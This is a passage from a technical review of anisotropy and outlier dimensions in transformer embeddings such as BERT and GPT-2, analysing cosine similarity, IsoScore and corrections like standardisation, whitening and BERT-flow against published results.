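Here $m$ is the average of the vectors after each has been scaled to length 1, so the mean cosine measures only how far these scaled vectors are off-centre. A value of 0.506 gives $m$ a length of 0.71, which is also the average cosine between a token's vector and the common axis, and corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. This cone is much wider than the phrase "narrow cone" suggests. It is still narrow for a 768-dimensional space, where almost all random directions are within 6 degrees of a right angle to any given axis.

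### Off-centre, stretched or thin

A set of vectors can use its space unevenly without having a high mean cosine. Simple shapes in three dimensions illustrate the difference. The last column gives the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the shape.

| Shape | Mean cosine | Variance | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid ball around the origin | 0 | Equal in all directions | 3 |
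| The same ball, far from the origin | Close to 1 | Equal in all directions | 3 |
| Line segment centred on the origin | 0 | All in one direction | 1 |
| Surface of a sphere around the origin | 0 | Equal in all directions | 2 |

Moving the ball changes only its mean, but raises the mean cosine from 0 to nearly 1. The line segment is as uneven as possible, yet its mean cosine is 0 because half of its pairs of vectors point the same way and half point in opposite directions.

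A non-zero mean vector does not guarantee a high mean cosine. If the mean vector has length 5, the cosines are high when the vectors are close to it and low when they are widely scattered around it. A few very long vectors can also shift the mean without affecting most of the cosines.

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, argue that only the variances should count. Under their definition, a distribution is isotropic if its variance is the same in every direction, which means that its covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity matrix. To compute IsoScore, they rotate the data so that its coordinates are uncorrelated, take the variance $\lambda_i$ along each of the $n$ new axes, and measure how far these variances are from being equal. Their formula simplifies to

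$$\text{IsoScore}=\frac{N_{\text{eff}}-1}{n-1},\qquad N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

$N_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of directions across which the data varies evenly. It ranges from 1, when only one variance is above zero (a score of 0), to $n$, when all variances are equal (a score of 1). For two-dimensional data, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 1.6 when the variances are 3 and 1, and 1.03 when they are 75 and 1.

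Variance does not depend on the mean, so both balls in the table have an IsoScore of 1. For the same reason, subtracting the mean vector from BERT's embeddings leaves their IsoScore unchanged, although it brings the mean cosine close to zero. Rudman and colleagues use this to dispute Biś, Podkorytov and Liu's finding that subtracting the mean makes the space nearly isotropic. Biś and colleagues measured isotropy with the partition score, which is close to 1 for centred data however uneven the variances are.

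On Wikipedia text, BERT, DistilBERT, GPT and GPT-2 all had IsoScores below 0.18, equivalent to using fewer than 140 of 768 directions evenly. The scores did not fall significantly from early to late layers, whereas mean cosine similarity generally rises. Both can be true if the vectors' mean moves further from the origin with depth while their variance stays about as unevenly distributed across directions.

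Rudman and colleagues also found lower mean cosines than earlier studies. They attribute the difference to sampling noise, because they used 250,000 pairs and earlier studies used as few as 1,000. But sampling noise can explain only small differences, since a cosine lies between −1 and 1 and the standard error of a mean over 1,000 independent pairs is therefore at most about 0.03. Differences in the texts, the model weights or the choice of tokens are more likely causes.

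They conclude that mean cosine does not measure isotropy, which is correct under their definition. Mean cosine is still the more relevant quantity for anyone who compares vectors by cosine, because a shared offset raises cosine similarities even when the variance is equal in every direction.

### Splitting the cosine into coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel wanted to know which coordinates make BERT's cosines so high. Since the numerator of a cosine is a sum, the whole cosine splits into one term per coordinate:

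$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{768}\frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Averaging each term over many random pairs gives the coordinate's contribution $C_i$. The 768 contributions sum to $\hat A$, so $C_i/\hat A$ is the coordinate's share of the anisotropy. If all coordinates contributed equally, each share would be 0.13%.

Timkey and van Schijndel computed these shares from 500,000 random pairs of tokens, drawn from a sample of 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. In layer 11 of BERT, one coordinate supplied 88.4% of the mean cosine of 0.506. The next largest share was 0.3%, and the other 767 coordinates together supplied the remaining 0.059. In the last layer of RoBERTa, two coordinates supplied 66.3% and 26.2% of a mean cosine of 0.745. These are probably its two known outliers, coordinates 77 and 588. In Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, the largest share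 was 3.1% of a mean cosine of 0.130.

In layer 11, the large coordinate accounts for at least 45% of a vector's squared length on average. By the same reasoning as for the mean cosine, $C_i$ equals $m_i^2$, where $m_i$ is the coordinate's average in the scaled vectors, so $m_i$ must be about 0.67 or −0.67 in this layer. The average of the coordinate's square is never less than $m_i^2$, which is about 0.45.

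Deleting a coordinate does not lower the mean cosine by exactly that coordinate's share, because deletion also shortens the vectors, which increases the remaining terms. If the coordinate accounted for exactly 44.7% of every vector's squared length, the mean cosine after deletion would be 0.059/0.553, or 0.107, rather than 0.059.

### A high mean and control over the variation

A high mean cosine is not necessarily misleading. If one coordinate added exactly 0.4 to the similarity of every pair, the ranking of pairs would stay the same and still reflect the other coordinates. The coordinate is a more serious confound if it also determines which pairs have higher cosines.

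Take vectors with 767 independent coordinates that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, plus one large coordinate. The small coordinates add about 192 to the squared length of each vector, but in unrelated vectors their products cancel on average. If the large coordinate is $a$ in one vector and $b$ in the other, the expected cosine is approximately

$$\frac{ab}{\sqrt{(192+a^2)(192+b^2)}}.$$

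This gives a cosine of 0.12 if both large values are 5, 0.25 if they are 5 and 15, and 0.54 if both are 15. The small coordinates shift individual cosines by only about 0.02 or 0.03 in either direction. Two unrelated tokens therefore look more than four times as similar when both large values are 15 as when both are 5.

The effect on a whole corpus depends on how the large coordinate varies. The next table compares three hypothetical corpora. The third column gives the share of the variance in cosines explained by cosines computed from the other 767 coordinates alone, assuming those coordinates are normally distributed.

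| Large coordinate | Mean cosine | Variance explained without it | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 in every token | 0.54 | 77% | 1.00 |
| 5 in half the tokens, 15 in the rest | 0.29 | 2% | 0.09 |
| −15 in half the tokens, 15 in the rest | 0 | 0.1% | 0.003 |

Cosine similarity best reflects the other coordinates in the corpus with the highest mean cosine. In the last corpus, the large coordinate almost entirely determines cosine similarity, even though the mean cosine suggests perfect isotropy. The first row shows 77% rather than 100% because even a constant coordinate distorts cosine similarity somewhat. The combined length of the small coordinates varies from token to token, and the shorter it is, the more the constant dominates the vector's direction.

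Timkey and van Schijndel computed the cosines of random pairs of BERT vectors with all 768 coordinates, then again without the coordinate that contributed most to the average cosine. They squared the correlation between the two sets of cosines to measure how much removing the coordinate changed them. The cosines without that coordinate explained only 4.6% of the variance in the originals in layer 11 and 21.3% in layer 12. Removing three or five coordinates instead of one made almost no difference, so a single coordinate is responsible for the change in BERT's cosines.

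They also repeated the test for Euclidean distance, removing the coordinate with the highest variance:

| BERT layer | Mean cosine | Share of top coordinate | Cosine variance explained without it | Distance variance explained without the highest-variance coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.066 | 15.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 0.224 | 79.0% | 58.0% | 99.3% |
| 4 | 0.283 | 78.1% | 45.9% | 98.8% |
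| 6 | 0.382 | 79.2% | 34.3% | 98.8% |
| 8 | 0.326 | 66.8% | 40.0% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 0.396 | 81.7% | 11.9% | 76.2% |
| 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 4.6% | 43.4% |
| 12 | 0.370 | 68.6% | 21.3% | 99.0% |

The coordinate's share of the mean is a poor predictor of how much it affects the variation. Layers 2 and 6 have almost the same share, but removing the coordinate leaves 58% of the variance explained in one layer and 34% in the other.

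Euclidean distance is much less affected, except in layers 10 and 11. A coordinate with the same value in both vectors disappears from their distance, because distance depends on differences. In layer 12, no coordinate seems to vary enough to matter for distances, yet cosines still depend heavily on one of them. The likely reason is the length effect from the first imaginary corpus. In layer 11, the distances change as well, so there a large coordinate must differ considerably between tokens. (The comparison is safe only for BERT. For RoBERTa and XLNet, the paper prints identical figures for cosine and distance in every layer, which is almost certainly an error.)

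This limits what Ethayarajh's baseline can correct. Subtracting a layer's mean cosine removes a constant shift but does not change the ranking of pairs. In layer 11, that ranking would still mostly reflect one coordinate. Removing that coordinate's influence requires changing the vectors before computing the cosine, for example by standardising them.

### Whether a few coordinates make it an artifact

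Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy is an artifact of cosine similarity's sensitivity to a few coordinates, not a global property of the space. Luo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different choice of coordinates. They computed the mean cosine similarity of 1,000 token pairs sampled from movie reviews, then set the outliers to zero in the finished vectors, which they call clipping. Before clipping, RoBERTa's mean cosine was above 0.5 in every layer after the first. Clipping made both BERT and RoBERTa nearly isotropic.

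Luo and colleagues chose the coordinates with the most extreme values, whereas Timkey and van Schijndel ranked them by their contribution to the cosine. Both choices have much the same effect, which is good evidence that the outlier dimensions cause most of the high mean cosine. But "nearly isotropic" refers only to the mean cosine. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed five coordinates from each of their four models, the mean cosine never exceeded 0.25 in any layer, but the vectors could still share a clear direction at that level. Neither experiment shows whether the remaining coordinates have equal variance. Computing the IsoScore of the clipped vectors could help answer this.

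The number of coordinates involved is also a poor basis for inferring an artifact, because it depends on the choice of axes. Rotating all vectors together leaves the mean cosine unchanged but changes how much each coordinate contributes to it. Since $\hat A$ equals $\lVert m\rVert^2$, rotating the space until $m$ lies along a single axis makes that axis supply 100% of the anisotropy, in Word2Vec as well as in BERT. Conversely, a random rotation of BERT's vectors would spread the same anisotropy over hundreds of coordinates. A high mean cosine therefore always comes from one direction, but it is surprising that in BERT this direction nearly coincides with one of the model's own coordinate axes.

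That coincidence may reflect BERT's LayerNorm, which has a separate gain and bias for each coordinate and can therefore single one out. It also lets researchers correct for the offset by simply leaving that coordinate out. The hidden vectors really are off-centre, and the damage from removing BERT's outliers suggests that the network uses the coordinate responsible. But a high mean cosine does not show that BERT represents all words almost alike. In the first imaginary corpus, the vectors have a mean cosine of 0.54 and still differ freely in 767 coordinates.

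### Isotropic clusters

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* that models such as BERT are isotropic when viewed at the right scale. They found isolated clusters of vectors and low-dimensional manifolds, which are curved surfaces that can wind through many directions without filling the space. They measured mean cosine and intrinsic dimension, so a thin but well-centred cluster could be isotropic by mean cosine but not by intrinsic dimension.

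A space can be anisotropic even when each cluster in it is isotropic, and one large coordinate can produce this pattern. In the second imaginary corpus, the tokens with a value of 5 form one cluster and those with 15 form another. Each cluster alone has an IsoScore of 1.00, but together they score 0.09 because the gap between them stretches the space in one direction. Clusters in BERT may arise partly this way, since rogue dimensions take distinctive values for the period and the first token of the input. However, nobody seems to have checked how many clusters disappear when these dimensions are removed.

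Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy*, tested the local structure directly. They divided each model's vectors into clusters with k-means, subtracted each cluster's mean and measured isotropy within the clusters. BERT and RoBERTa became almost isotropic, but GPT-2 remained far from it, which contradicts Cai and colleagues. Rajaee and Pilehvar suggest that the results differ because Cai and colleagues used cosine similarity, a different measure from their own. Subtracting the means removes any value that a cluster's tokens share, including that of an outlier dimension, so the improvement in BERT is what one would expect if outliers cause much of the anisotropy. The GPT-2 result shows that the procedure does not guarantee isotropy.

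*On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) takes the local isotropy that Cai and colleagues found within clusters as a sign that transformers can already use the expressive capacity of their embedding space. The low IsoScores seem to suggest the opposite, but they are not necessarily a defect. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) argues that a space cannot in general have both equal variance in all directions and tight, well-separated clusters. If a model needs to keep groups of tokens apart, its variance may have to be somewhat uneven across directions.

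### Anisotropy as a product of attention

Godey and colleagues define anisotropy by mean cosine, as Ethayarajh does, but argue that it is inherent to the attention mechanism. They tested models that read and predict single characters or bytes, and so have hardly any rare tokens. Every one was clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and those that used only characters or bytes tended to be more anisotropic than the rest. A common earlier explanation is that training to predict words keeps pushing the vectors of rare and unused tokens in the same direction, and the whole space drifts with them. If this were the only cause, the character and byte models should have little anisotropy.

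Speech transformers were also anisotropic, with a mean cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer of every model. Most image transformers were anisotropic in some layers, but the Vision Transformer had low mean cosines throughout and MiT seemed to be isotropic. These exceptions show that a transformer need not be very anisotropic, so calling anisotropy "inherent" is too strong. Results for image models built on convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, do not clearly link anisotropy to attention. All but one of those tested were isotropic, including CvT, which also uses self-attention. The exception, ResNet-50, has no self-attention.

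Godey and colleagues also tested whether anisotropy always comes with drift by comparing each layer's mean cosine with the length of its mean vector. They found a correlation across layers in BERT and RoBERTa but not in some speech models, and inferred that anisotropy can exist without drift. This does not follow, because in any model a high mean cosine requires the vectors to share a direction once they are scaled to unit length. The length of the unscaled mean also depends on how long the vectors are in each layer, and differences in length between layers can hide the relationship.

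To study attention itself, they took a single untrained transformer layer with BERT's initial weights and gave it random token embeddings. They then added the same vector to every embedding and gradually made it longer. Short vectors had little effect, but as the vector grew, the layer distributed its attention more unevenly. In a second experiment, they followed one of the MultiBERTs through training and averaged the queries and keys of each head over all tokens. In almost all heads, the average query and the average key came to point in similar or opposite directions. As their dot product grew in magnitude, attention became more concentrated on a few tokens. They suggest that anisotropy may help the model by allowing such sharp attention.

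The growing dot product cannot be the reason, however. Write each query as the head's average query plus a deviation, $q_i=\bar q+\delta q_i$, and each key as $k_j=\bar k+\delta k_j$. The score before scaling is then

$$q_i\cdot k_j=\bar q\cdot\bar k+\delta q_i\cdot\bar k+\bar q\cdot\delta k_j+\delta q_i\cdot\delta k_j .$$

The first two terms are the same for every token $j$, so the softmax cancels them, however large they are. An off-centre space can sharpen attention only through the third term, in which a large average query magnifies differences between keys. This term does not depend on the attending position $i$, so it shifts attention toward the same tokens at every position. This would appear as a vertical stripe on an attention map.

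Anisotropy in this sense could therefore be closely related to attention sinks. It would also fit the finding that one coordinate dominates. A nearly constant outlier shifts every query in the same way, so a single one can push all 64 coordinates of the average query off-centre. The outlier may explain where the offset lies, and training may keep the offset because the model needs sharp attention.

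The evidence for the second half of that account is weak. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they show correlations rather than causes, and that they have not ruled out the possibility of sharp attention without anisotropy. They also did not break down their cosine similarities by coordinate. The BERT models that Bondarenko and colleagues trained with clipped softmax would make a good test, because their attention heads can produce zero output without extreme attention scores. If the pressure for extreme scores produces anisotropy, those models should have a much lower mean cosine similarity than an ordinary BERT trained on the same text.

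## Similarity comparisons: conclusions that change after correction

Some well-known findings about BERT's vectors largely describe one or two large coordinates. Under cosine similarity, BERT's last layers seem to contain little information about word meaning, and a word's vector seems to depend heavily on the sentence around it. When researchers put all coordinates on the same scale, the first finding disappears and the second weakens. Corrections also bring BERT's sentence similarity scores closer to human ratings. However, corrected random word vectors match those ratings almost as well, so this gain is weak evidence about BERT itself.

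### Word meaning in the late layers

Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020) found that cosine similarities in the final layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet had little or no correlation with human ratings of word similarity. One explanation is that these layers specialise in the training task and lose other information. Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether rogue dimensions hide the information instead.

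The word pairs and their human ratings came from four datasets: RG65, WS353, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500. Each word was represented by the average of its vectors in 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. Excluding words without enough sentences left 1,894 words and 4,577 pairs. In each layer, the rank correlation between cosine similarity and human rating was computed with and without corrections.

Standardisation worked best, improving the correlation with human ratings in every layer of all four models except the early layers of BERT. After correction, late layers matched human ratings at least as well as middle layers did. Standardisation only shifts and rescales each coordinate, in the same way for every word, so it cannot add information about a particular word. The late layers must therefore have contained that information before correction.

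This result concerns words in general, because averaging over hundreds of sentences removes most of what any one context contributes. The test leaves open how well a late-layer vector from a single sentence reflects the word's meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel also give the four datasets equal weight, although RG65 has at most 65 pairs and SimVerb-3500 up to 3,500. A few pairs in RG65 can therefore noticeably shift the average across datasets.

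The correction also does not explain every case in which late layers do worse. Liu and colleagues, whom Timkey and van Schijndel cite, found that BERT's middle layers outperform its final ones on language-understanding tasks. They trained classifiers on the vectors, and a trained classifier can give a large coordinate as little weight as necessary, so the final layers' specialisation in predicting masked words remains a reasonable explanation for that result.

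### The same word in different sentences

Ethayarajh used self-similarity, the average cosine between a word's vectors in different sentences, to measure how much context changes those vectors. After he subtracted the mean cosine between random words, self-similarity fell with depth, and he concluded that upper layers produce highly context-specific vectors.

Luo and colleagues repeated the measurement with 1,000 words from movie reviews, each occurring in at least ten sentences. They too found the lowest self-similarity in the upper layers of BERT and RoBERTa. But setting the outliers to zero raised self-similarity, so the uncorrected measure exaggerates the effect of context.

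Subtracting the mean cosine fails to prevent this because a large coordinate also shrinks the differences between cosines. Suppose that one coordinate has the same sign in every vector and always makes up a share $p$ of the squared length. If $c$ is the cosine computed from the other 767 coordinates, then

$$\cos(u,v)=p+(1-p)\,c .$$

Subtracting the average for random words from the average for occurrences of the same word gives

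$$\overline{\cos}_{\text{same}}-\overline{\cos}_{\text{random}}=(1-p)\,(\bar c_{\text{same}}-\bar c_{\text{random}}) .$$

The subtraction removes $p$ but leaves the difference multiplied by $1-p$. The next table shows the effect for a hypothetical word whose true difference, $\bar c_{\text{same}}-\bar c_{\text{random}}$, is 0.5 in every layer. The values of $p$ are Timkey and van Schijndel's estimates of how much BERT's largest coordinate contributes to the mean cosine.

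| BERT layer | $p$ | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 11 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

Between layers 2 and 11, the measured difference falls by a third, although the other 767 coordinates do not become more context-specific. The table is only an approximation because real outliers vary between tokens, but the outlier coordinate probably causes part of the decline that Ethayarajh found in BERT.

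When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five coordinates that contributed most to the mean cosine, self-similarity was high in every layer of all four models. The change was greatest in GPT-2 and XLNet. In some layers of these two models, two occurrences of the same word had seemed no more alike than two random words, but after the removal they were clearly more alike.

Part of the original claim still holds after the same removal. Words within a sentence became steadily more similar to one another with depth, as expected if each layer mixes in more context. The upper layers add information about the sentence, but they keep much more of the word's identity than one would infer from the uncorrected cosines.

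### Word senses and sentences after clipping

Luo and colleagues also tested whether clipping the outliers helps to distinguish word senses. They used WiC, a dataset of sentence pairs that share a word, where the task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. They classified the meaning as the same if the cosine similarity between the word's two vectors exceeded a threshold, and they tried nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 on 5,428 pairs.

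Clipping raised BERT's best accuracy from 67.5% to 68.4% and RoBERTa's from 69.0% to 69.9%. Always answering "same" gives 50%. BERT's gain is about 49 more correct answers, and some of it may come from the choice of thresholds. Outliers push the cosines into a narrow range near 1, so few of the nine thresholds are useful, and RoBERTa's best threshold before clipping was 0.9, the highest tested. Testing thresholds in steps of 0.01 would show whether clipping still helps when the threshold is well chosen.

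BERT's best layer moved from 7 to 10 after clipping. This fits the finding that rogue dimensions hide lexical information in late layers, but comparing only the best layers is weak evidence for it.

The results for whole sentences are less uniform. Luo and colleagues averaged each sentence's token vectors and compared the cosines between sentences with human similarity ratings on seven datasets. The table gives the rank correlations, multiplied by 100, with the best layer in parentheses. GloVe, like Word2Vec, assigns each word one fixed vector.

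| Dataset | GloVe | BERT | BERT, clipped | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 58.02 | 58.61 (3) | 63.06 (2) | 56.60 (11) | 60.61 (11) |
| SICK-R | 53.76 | 60.78 (2) | 61.74 (2) | 64.68 (11) | 64.82 (11) |
| STS-12 | 55.14 | 48.00 (1) | 50.40 (1) | 40.00 (1) | 43.44 (1) |
| STS-13 | 70.66 | 61.19 (12) | 61.44 (1) | 58.33 (11) | 59.72 (11) |
| STS-14 | 59.73 | 50.10 (12) | 54.52 (2) | 49.79 (8) | 51.92 (3) |
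| STS-15 | 68.25 | 61.15 (1) | 67.00 (2) | 64.39 (9) | 66.15 (3) |
| STS-16 | 63.66 | 62.38 (12) | 64.18 (2) | 64.82 (11) | 67.14 (11) |

Clipping improves every score, by between 0.14 and 5.85 points. After clipping, BERT's best layer is the first or second on all seven datasets. Late layers may preserve word meaning as well as earlier ones, but their averaged and clipped vectors are not BERT's best representation of a sentence. GloVe still outperforms the clipped models on four datasets. Luo and colleagues write that it does so on all five sets from 2012 to 2016, but in their own figures both clipped models score higher than GloVe on the 2016 set. They conclude that anisotropy explains only part of BERT's poor performance.

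### Formulas and data needs of the corrections

Researchers have proposed at least eight ways to correct vectors before comparing them. Here $x$ is a vector with 768 coordinates, $\mu$ is the mean vector of a corpus, and $\sigma$ contains the standard deviation of each coordinate.

| Correction | Replacement for $x$ | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | $x$ with the outliers set to 0 | The indices of the outliers |
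| Mean subtraction | $x-\mu$ | The mean of a corpus |
| Standardisation | $(x-\mu)/\sigma$, for each coordinate | Means and standard deviations |
| Rank correlation | The ranks of the coordinates of $x$, from 1 to 768 | Only the two vectors |
| All-but-the-top | $(x-\mu)-\sum_{j=1}^{D}\big(u_j\cdot(x-\mu)\big)u_j$ | The $D$ directions $u_j$ with the most variance |
| Cluster-based removal | The same, with the mean and directions of $x$'s cluster | A clustering with enough vectors per cluster |
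| Whitening | $(x-\mu)\,U\Lambda^{-1/2}$ | The full covariance matrix, $U\Lambda U^{\top}$ |
| BERT-flow | $f^{-1}(x)$ | A trained invertible network $f$ |

Clipping is the easiest correction to understand, but it requires finding the outliers first, and they differ between models. It also fails if anisotropy has another source. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (Stankevičius and Lukoševičius, 2025) cites a finding that multilingual BERT lacks outliers like those of the English model but is still anisotropic. Kovaleva and colleagues did find damaging outliers in multilingual BERT, so whether the model has them may depend on how one defines an outlier.

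**Mean subtraction** doesn't remove a coordinate's influence on cosine similarity if that coordinate varies a lot. In the imaginary corpus from the discussion of anisotropy, the large coordinate is 5 in half the tokens and 15 in the rest, while the other 767 each have a standard deviation of 0.5. After subtraction, the large coordinate is −5 or 5, so it adds −25 or 25 to the numerator of every cosine. The sum of the other 767 products has a standard deviation of only about 7. The mean cosine drops from 0.29 to zero, but the large coordinate still accounts for about 93% of the variance in the cosines.

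Standardisation also divides the large coordinate by its standard deviation of 5. That coordinate then adds only −1 or 1 to the numerator, while the sum of the other products has a standard deviation of about 28.

Timkey and van Schijndel found that subtracting the mean alone improved agreement with human word ratings in most layers, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates with very high variance still determined the cosines. It worked for BERT, even though a high-variance coordinate strongly affects distances in layers 10 and 11. That coordinate may mostly separate periods and the first token from everything else, which would have little effect on this comparison because the rated word pairs contain no periods and averaging over hundreds of sentences evens out differences in position. If so, mean subtraction could still fail on individual BERT tokens.

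Standardisation gives all coordinates the same variance but leaves their correlations in place. If every pair of the 768 coordinates had a correlation of 0.1, one direction would still have about 78 times the variance of a single coordinate, or 10% of the total. Standardisation also scales up coordinates that hardly vary, so noise in them counts as much as real differences in other coordinates.

Rank correlation does not need a corpus. A coordinate that is the largest in both vectors adds only about 0.004 to their rank correlation, however large it is. By contrast, one coordinate contributes 0.45 to the mean cosine in BERT's layer 11. But if the means differ across many coordinates, all vectors share a similar ordering, and unrelated tokens still look alike. Timkey and van Schijndel found that using ranks improved agreement with human ratings in every layer of every model, though often by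 less than standardisation or all-but-the-top.

The results of all-but-the-top depend heavily on $D$, the number of directions removed. Mu and Viswanath, who proposed the method, suggest removing about one direction per hundred coordinates, which gives seven for BERT-base. With seven removed, similarities from the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still agreed poorly with human ratings. Removing one worked better for RoBERTa, but no number helped much in GPT-2. High-variance directions may also contain useful information, which the method deletes entirely. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius describe gentler versions that reduce the variance of the leading directions instead of removing them.

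Cluster-based removal applies all-but-the-top separately within groups of similar vectors. Rajaee and Pilehvar proposed it because BERT's vectors form clusters with different dominant directions. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius report that Rajaee and Pilehvar found that grammatical structure and verb tense obscured word senses, and that removing the local directions reduced this effect. However, the method can distort comparisons between clusters. If "bank" as a business forms one cluster and "bank" as the side of a river forms another, subtracting each cluster's mean removes much of the difference between the two senses. The result also depends on the number of clusters, and directions estimated from small clusters are unreliable.

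### Whitening and BERT-flow on sentences

Whitening removes correlations as well as differences in variance. In *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, Su, Cao and colleagues (2021) compute the covariance matrix of a set of sentence vectors and decompose it into $U\Lambda U^{\top}$. The columns of $U$ are uncorrelated directions, and the diagonal of $\Lambda$ contains the variance along each one. Multiplying a centred vector by $U$ expresses it in these directions, and then multiplying by $\Lambda^{-1/2}$ gives each direction a variance of 1.

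*WhiteningBERT* (2021) uses the same transformation but does not divide by the number of sentences when computing the covariance. This rescales all vectors equally, so the cosines stay the same.

Whitening 768 coordinates requires estimating a covariance matrix with 295,296 distinct entries, while standardising them requires only 1,536 numbers. With 768 sentences or fewer, at least one direction has zero variance, so full whitening is impossible. Even with more data, whitening scales up the lowest-variance directions most, whether they contain meaning or noise. Su and colleagues therefore also tried keeping only the 256 highest-variance directions, which cuts storage by two thirds and often improves the scores slightly.

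Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, trained a neural network to turn BERT's sentence vectors into normally distributed ones. Their method, BERT-flow, leaves BERT unchanged and trains an invertible function $f$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log p\big(f^{-1}(x)\big)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f^{-1}(x)}{\partial x}\right|\right],$$

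where $p$ is the density of a standard normal distribution. The first term rewards mapping sentences to points that are likely under this distribution. The second prevents the function from squeezing them all into the same small region. Unlike whitening, the function can bend the space as well as stretch and rotate it.

Both methods need sentences but no similarity ratings. The researchers used either all sentences of the dataset under test, including the test portion, or sentences from MNLI and SNLI, two large natural language inference (NLI) datasets. The table shows the results for BERT-base, again as rank correlations multiplied by 100.

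| Dataset | Uncorrected | Flow, NLI | Flow, test dataset | Whitening, NLI | Whitening, test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 59.04 | 58.56 | 70.72 | 68.19 | 71.34 |
| STS-12 | 57.86 | 59.54 | 63.48 | 61.69 | 63.62 |
| STS-13 | 61.97 | 64.69 | 72.14 | 65.70 | 73.02 |
| STS-14 | 62.49 | 64.66 | 68.42 | 66.02 | 69.23 |
| STS-15 | 70.96 | 72.92 | 73.77 | 75.11 | 74.52 |
| STS-16 | 69.76 | 71.84 | 75.37 | 73.11 | 72.15 |
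| SICK-R | 63.75 | 65.44 | 63.11 | 63.60 | 60.60 |

Whitening does about as well as the more complicated BERT-flow, so the simple linear correction seems to achieve most of the improvement. The effect depends heavily on the sentences used to fit the correction. On STS-B, BERT-flow raises the score by almost 12 points when fitted to the test sentences but slightly lowers it when fitted to NLI data. Researchers comparing two new sentences usually have no large sample from the same source, so their results will probably be closer to those in the NLI columns.

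On SICK-R, whitening lowers the score with either source of fitting data. Su and colleagues reached 66.52 by fitting the whitening to NLI data and keeping 109 directions, but they chose 109 by searching over the test scores, and it may not work elsewhere.

The choice of layers matters as much as the correction. Li and colleagues report 47.29 on STS-B for BERT's last layer alone, compared with 59.04 for the uncorrected vectors in the table. Those average the first and last layers, as Su and colleagues discovered from the code, although Li and colleagues describe them as an average of the last two. Adding the first layer therefore gains about 12 points without any correction. For the last layer alone, Li and colleagues compared several corrections on STS-B:

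| Correction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 47.29 |
| Remove 1 leading direction | 51.79 |
| Standardise | 55.46 |
| Remove 10 leading directions | 60.40 |
| Standardise, then remove 6 leading directions | 63.51 |
| BERT-flow | 65.62 |

Standardisation was the best correction for word similarity, but here it does worse than removing ten directions. This could be because standardisation leaves the coordinates correlated. Li and colleagues attribute BERT-flow's advantage to its invertibility, which means it discards no information. Invertibility cannot be the whole explanation, because standardisation is also invertible and scores ten points lower.

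Li and colleagues also found that BERT's uncorrected similarity scores depend too much on shared wording. They measured edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sentence into another. "I like this restaurant" and "I dislike this restaurant" are close by this measure but opposite in meaning. On the STS-B validation set, edit distance had a correlation of −0.50 with BERT's cosines but only −0.25 with human ratings. After the flow correction, the correlation with BERT's cosines weakened to −0.28. A study that used raw cosines could conclude that BERT mostly represents wording, when much of that effect comes from how the study compares the vectors.

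### Better scores from random vectors

Higher agreement with human ratings does not show that a correction uncovers what BERT has learned. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius applied similar techniques to simpler models, including one that assigns every token a random vector. On sentence similarity, the corrected random vectors almost matched vectors derived from BERT. Random vectors contain no meaning, so their scores must come from shared words and how the method weights them. Part of BERT's improvement may come from these same sources.

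Stankevičius and Lukoševičius cite studies in which removing the most frequent tokens before averaging greatly improved BERT's sentence similarity scores. Frequent tokens such as the period often have extreme values in the rogue dimensions, so removing them may partly do the same thing as correcting the vectors. Applying every correction to random vectors as well would show how much of the improvement depends on BERT and how much any set of vectors would get.

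This objection applies less to the word-similarity results. Random vectors for different words have no systematic similarity, so rescaling them could not produce a correlation with human ratings.

### Comparing layers and models as a whole

Researchers also compare entire layers or models, for example to check whether two versions of BERT represent the same sentences similarly. Two common methods for this handle constant coordinates well, but a single high-variance coordinate can still determine their results almost entirely.

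Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two models by computing the similarity of every pair of $n$ inputs in each model, then correlating the two lists of similarities. The method can also compare a model with human ratings or brain activity, because it doesn't match individual coordinates.

Adding the same amount to every cosine does not change the correlation between two lists of similarities. A coordinate that is large but constant across inputs therefore does limited harm, with either cosine similarity or Euclidean distance. A coordinate that varies strongly across inputs still affects both measures. Using a rank correlation between the lists doesn't help, because the coordinate has already determined which pairs rank highest. The coordinates within each vector would have to be ranked before the similarities are computed.

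Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, whose rows are the vectors of the same inputs in each model. After subtracting the mean of every column, its linear version computes

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result is 1 if the two sets of vectors differ only by a shift, a rotation and an overall change of scale. The centring removes constant coordinates completely, but the squares give extra weight to those with high variance.

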